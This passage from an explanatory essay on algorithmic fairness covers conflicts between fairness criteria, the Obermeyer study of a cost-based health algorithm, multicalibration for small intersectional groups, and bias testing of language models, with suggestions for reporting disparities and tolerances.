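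The system can also change base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. By the equation above, the groups' base rates must then become equal, unless the system makes no false positives. A lender that helped more members of group B repay would remove the source of the conflict, which no adjustment to the model can do.

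Monitoring can show whether a compromise still holds, though it cannot remove the conflict. If a recession cuts group B's base rate from 40% to 30%, the better model described above would have a precision of 77.4% in that group, and the precision gap between the groups would be 11 points.

### When the outcome record is wrong

Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups commit an offence, and police arrest 90% of the offenders in one group but 60% in the other. The recorded offence rates would be 36% and 24%. Measured against those records, a tool that predicted arrest perfectly would satisfy equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration. Yet it would flag 360 of every 1,000 people in one group and 240 in the other, although both groups offend equally often.

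The best-known real case comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The model did not use race. It scored patients by their predicted medical costs in the coming year, as a stand-in for how much care they would need. It automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

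The model looked fair when checked against costs. Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147, compared with $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital monitoring calibration by race would have seen differences of about 3% to 4%. Obermeyer and colleagues write that by this metric "one could call the algorithm unbiased".

The algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care accurately, but its scores were badly biased as a measure of their health needs. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The bias arose because the health system spent less on Black patients, on average $1,801 a year less than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible causes of the lower spending include difficulty in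 getting to appointments, less trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors.

To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients chosen automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on different outcomes, and this had a smaller but still large effect.

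| Outcome the model learned to predict | Share of all costs among the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions among the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its developers had trained it to find. Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of Black patients who joined the programme, which was 19.2%, compared with an expected 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

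More monitoring of the same kind would have made the hospital more confident in the wrong answer. Researchers found the bias only when they used a second measure, such as blood tests and counts of illnesses. Even a routine review of the cost measure might not have revealed it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured outcome.

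The repair worked well once the problem was known. The manufacturer confirmed the finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients. With a new outcome that combined health and cost, the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same scores, fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. Chronic conditions are only one indicator of health, and an imperfect record of need, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

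*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

### Eighty small groups

Even if outcomes were recorded correctly, many groups would contain too few people to detect smaller gaps reliably. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two disability statuses make 80 combinations. If a lender makes 10,000 decisions and the groups are the same size, each contains 125 people. With selection rates near 50%, the smallest gap that a test comparing one group with everybody else can reliably detect is about 13 percentage points. After a Bonferroni correction for 80 comparisons, the smallest detectable gap rises to about 19 points.

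Real groups are rarely the same size. Suppose an ethnic group makes up 2% of applicants, a quarter of them are in the oldest age band, half of those are women and a tenth of those women are disabled. The lender would expect two or three such applicants in 10,000. More data helps, but the lender would need 500,000 decisions to collect 125 such applicants, and the population may have changed by then.

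An audit that checks only the larger groups can miss unfairness to smaller groups within them. Suppose a lender approves every man in group A and every woman in group B, and refuses everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, men and women are approved at the same rate, and so are groups A and B, but women in group A and men in group B never get a loan. Kearns and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2018 and proposed subgroup fairness, which limits disparities across many overlapping groups at once.

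Multicalibration does the same for calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives the example of a hospital score that is calibrated overall but may be too high for older patients or too low for those from a particular clinic. The hospital could recalibrate each group separately, but an older patient at that clinic belongs to both groups, and correcting the scores for one group can make them less accurate for the other. A typical multicalibration method searches for a group and score where predictions are wrong, adjusts those people's scores, and repeats until it finds no large error.

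These methods provide guarantees even for groups that nobody thought to check individually, provided the recorded features can describe them. But the guarantees usually either exempt very small groups or weight each group's error by its share of the population. If a rule limits share × gap to 0.01, a group that makes up 1.25% of applicants can have a gap of 80 percentage points and still pass.

Multicalibration also requires more data than ordinary calibration when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the sample needed for an error of ε then grows roughly as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. If the list of groups is fixed, the sample needed grows at the lower rate. *The Sample Complexity of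 Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* shows that estimating an existing model's multicalibration error, as an auditor would, can take more computation than building a multicalibrated model.

Neither method helps when a model predicts the wrong outcome. Even if the hospital had made its cost predictions multicalibrated, and so accurate for thousands of groups, it would still have misjudged who was ill.

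### Agreeing on the facts but not on fairness

Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". People disagree over fairness criteria partly because predictions are used for different purposes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second examination, because a missed patient gets no further check. It favours equal false positive rates for detention, because each false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended.

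Whether an error harms or helps someone depends on how the rating is used. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, and the false positive rate is 40% in one group and 20% in another. People who would not have reoffended then serve an average of 2.4 months longer in the first group than in the second. If the rating instead brings help with housing and work, a false positive does the defendant little harm, and people wrongly rated low-risk have more reason to complain because they miss out on that help.

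People can also disagree about a single use. Two people who accept the lender's base rates may still disagree about whether the lender should only judge applicants accurately or also help undo group B's disadvantages, even if more borrowers default. A more precise estimate of the base rates would not settle this disagreement.

Evidence does help when the disagreement is about a fact. If the two disagree about whether group B repays less because lenders charged it more, they can compare members of both groups who borrowed on the same terms. Monitoring can also show each side how many loans are refused and how many borrowers default under its preferred criterion. Some people change their minds when they see those numbers.

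Someone must still choose a system's objective. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that an audit that begins after an institution has made this choice can give a political decision the authority of a technical one. They want audits to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains from it or bears its errors, and who can contest its decisions, and they want affected people to influence the objective before deployment. This process could have let people challenge the choice of cost over health much earlier, although it cannot guarantee that participants will agree.

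### Fairness for a model with many uses

A credit model has one purpose, so people can at least debate the right fairness criterion for it, but a language model may write a cover letter in one conversation and explain a diagnosis in the next. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a model cannot be fair in general, even by a single demanding criterion.

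One argument is that sensitive information is hard to remove from data. A bank can delete the gender column, but other columns may still reveal gender. Ordinary text contains many clues to gender, nationality and class, and deleting them would destroy much of its meaning. Some tasks also require sensitive information. A lender should usually ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient could be pregnant.

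Group criteria raise a different difficulty because they need a defined population. A court can check error rates for defendants in its county, but nobody can say which population a general-purpose model should treat equally. Anthis and colleagues also recall the controversy in February 2024 over Google's Gemini, which varied race and gender in pictures of historical soldiers and politicians who were almost all men of European descent. That variety was inaccurate, though it might be welcome in a picture of a modern office.

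Components that are each fair can also combine into an unfair system. Suppose people must pass two screening models, each of which passes half of group A and half of group B. If the same members of group A pass both models, half of group A gets through. If the members of group B who pass one model all fail the other, no one in group B gets through.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is conceptual, not a mathematical proof, and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the difficulties. Their claim that several group criteria cannot hold together in real settings "even to an approximation" is too strong given the results of Bell and colleagues, but their practical advice does not depend on it. They recommend testing models in specific uses and ask developers to share information about how people actually use them.

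Testing models on one specific use can still help a buyer choose between them. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) compared 18 language models that graded call-centre staff from transcripts. Changing irrelevant details reversed 5.4% to 13.0% of the verdicts, depending on the model. No model reached parity, but models with similar accuracy differed considerably in bias, so an employer could reduce the problem by choosing a less biased one.

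In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) reply to the view that no single model can be fair and that each application should set its own rules. They think this makes common reporting standards more necessary, because results are otherwise impossible to compare. To show why, they had one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women, and counted how often stereotyped words appeared. The table gives the highest rate among the four groups.

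| Type of request | Highest rate of stereotyped words | Result under a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% | Fails |
| Continue a story | 23% | Fails |
| List the points of a workplace incident | 13% | Fails |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% | Passes |

An evaluator would have approved the model after testing it only with memos, but rejected it after testing it only with stories. The four groups looked almost the same when all the requests were combined. Repeating the same requests with different random settings changed the highest rate, which ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%.

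Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card" on which developers would disclose the prompts, groups, scoring method, pass mark and treatment of refusals used in a bias test. They concede that a company could choose prompts that make its system look fair, and that the card does not resolve disagreements about which groups and harms matter. The card would at least let critics repeat the test with different choices.

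### What "less biased" can mean

A claim that a system is less biased can be precise if it includes a disparity, a tolerance and the uncertainty of the measurement. For example, the lender might report that its gap in true positive rates fell from 8 percentage points last year to 3 this year, with a 95% interval from 1 to 5, and that its tolerance is 6. An interval this narrow requires about 3,100 known repayers in each group. The lender should also state that it counts a loan as repaid if the borrower has not defaulted within 12 months, and explain how it estimated the outcomes of refused applicants.

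Neither statistics nor the research literature provides the tolerance. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted threshold above which a model counts as unfair. Bell and colleagues advise organisations to set a threshold in advance, in consultation with the people affected and experts in the field. If the lender chose 6 points only after measuring 5, the limit would be little evidence of what it was prepared to accept.

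The claim covers only the stated disparity. The lender's gap in precision may have grown over the same year, so the lender should publish that figure too and explain why it gave priority to true positive rates. An applicant who cares more about precision can then dispute that choice while accepting the data.
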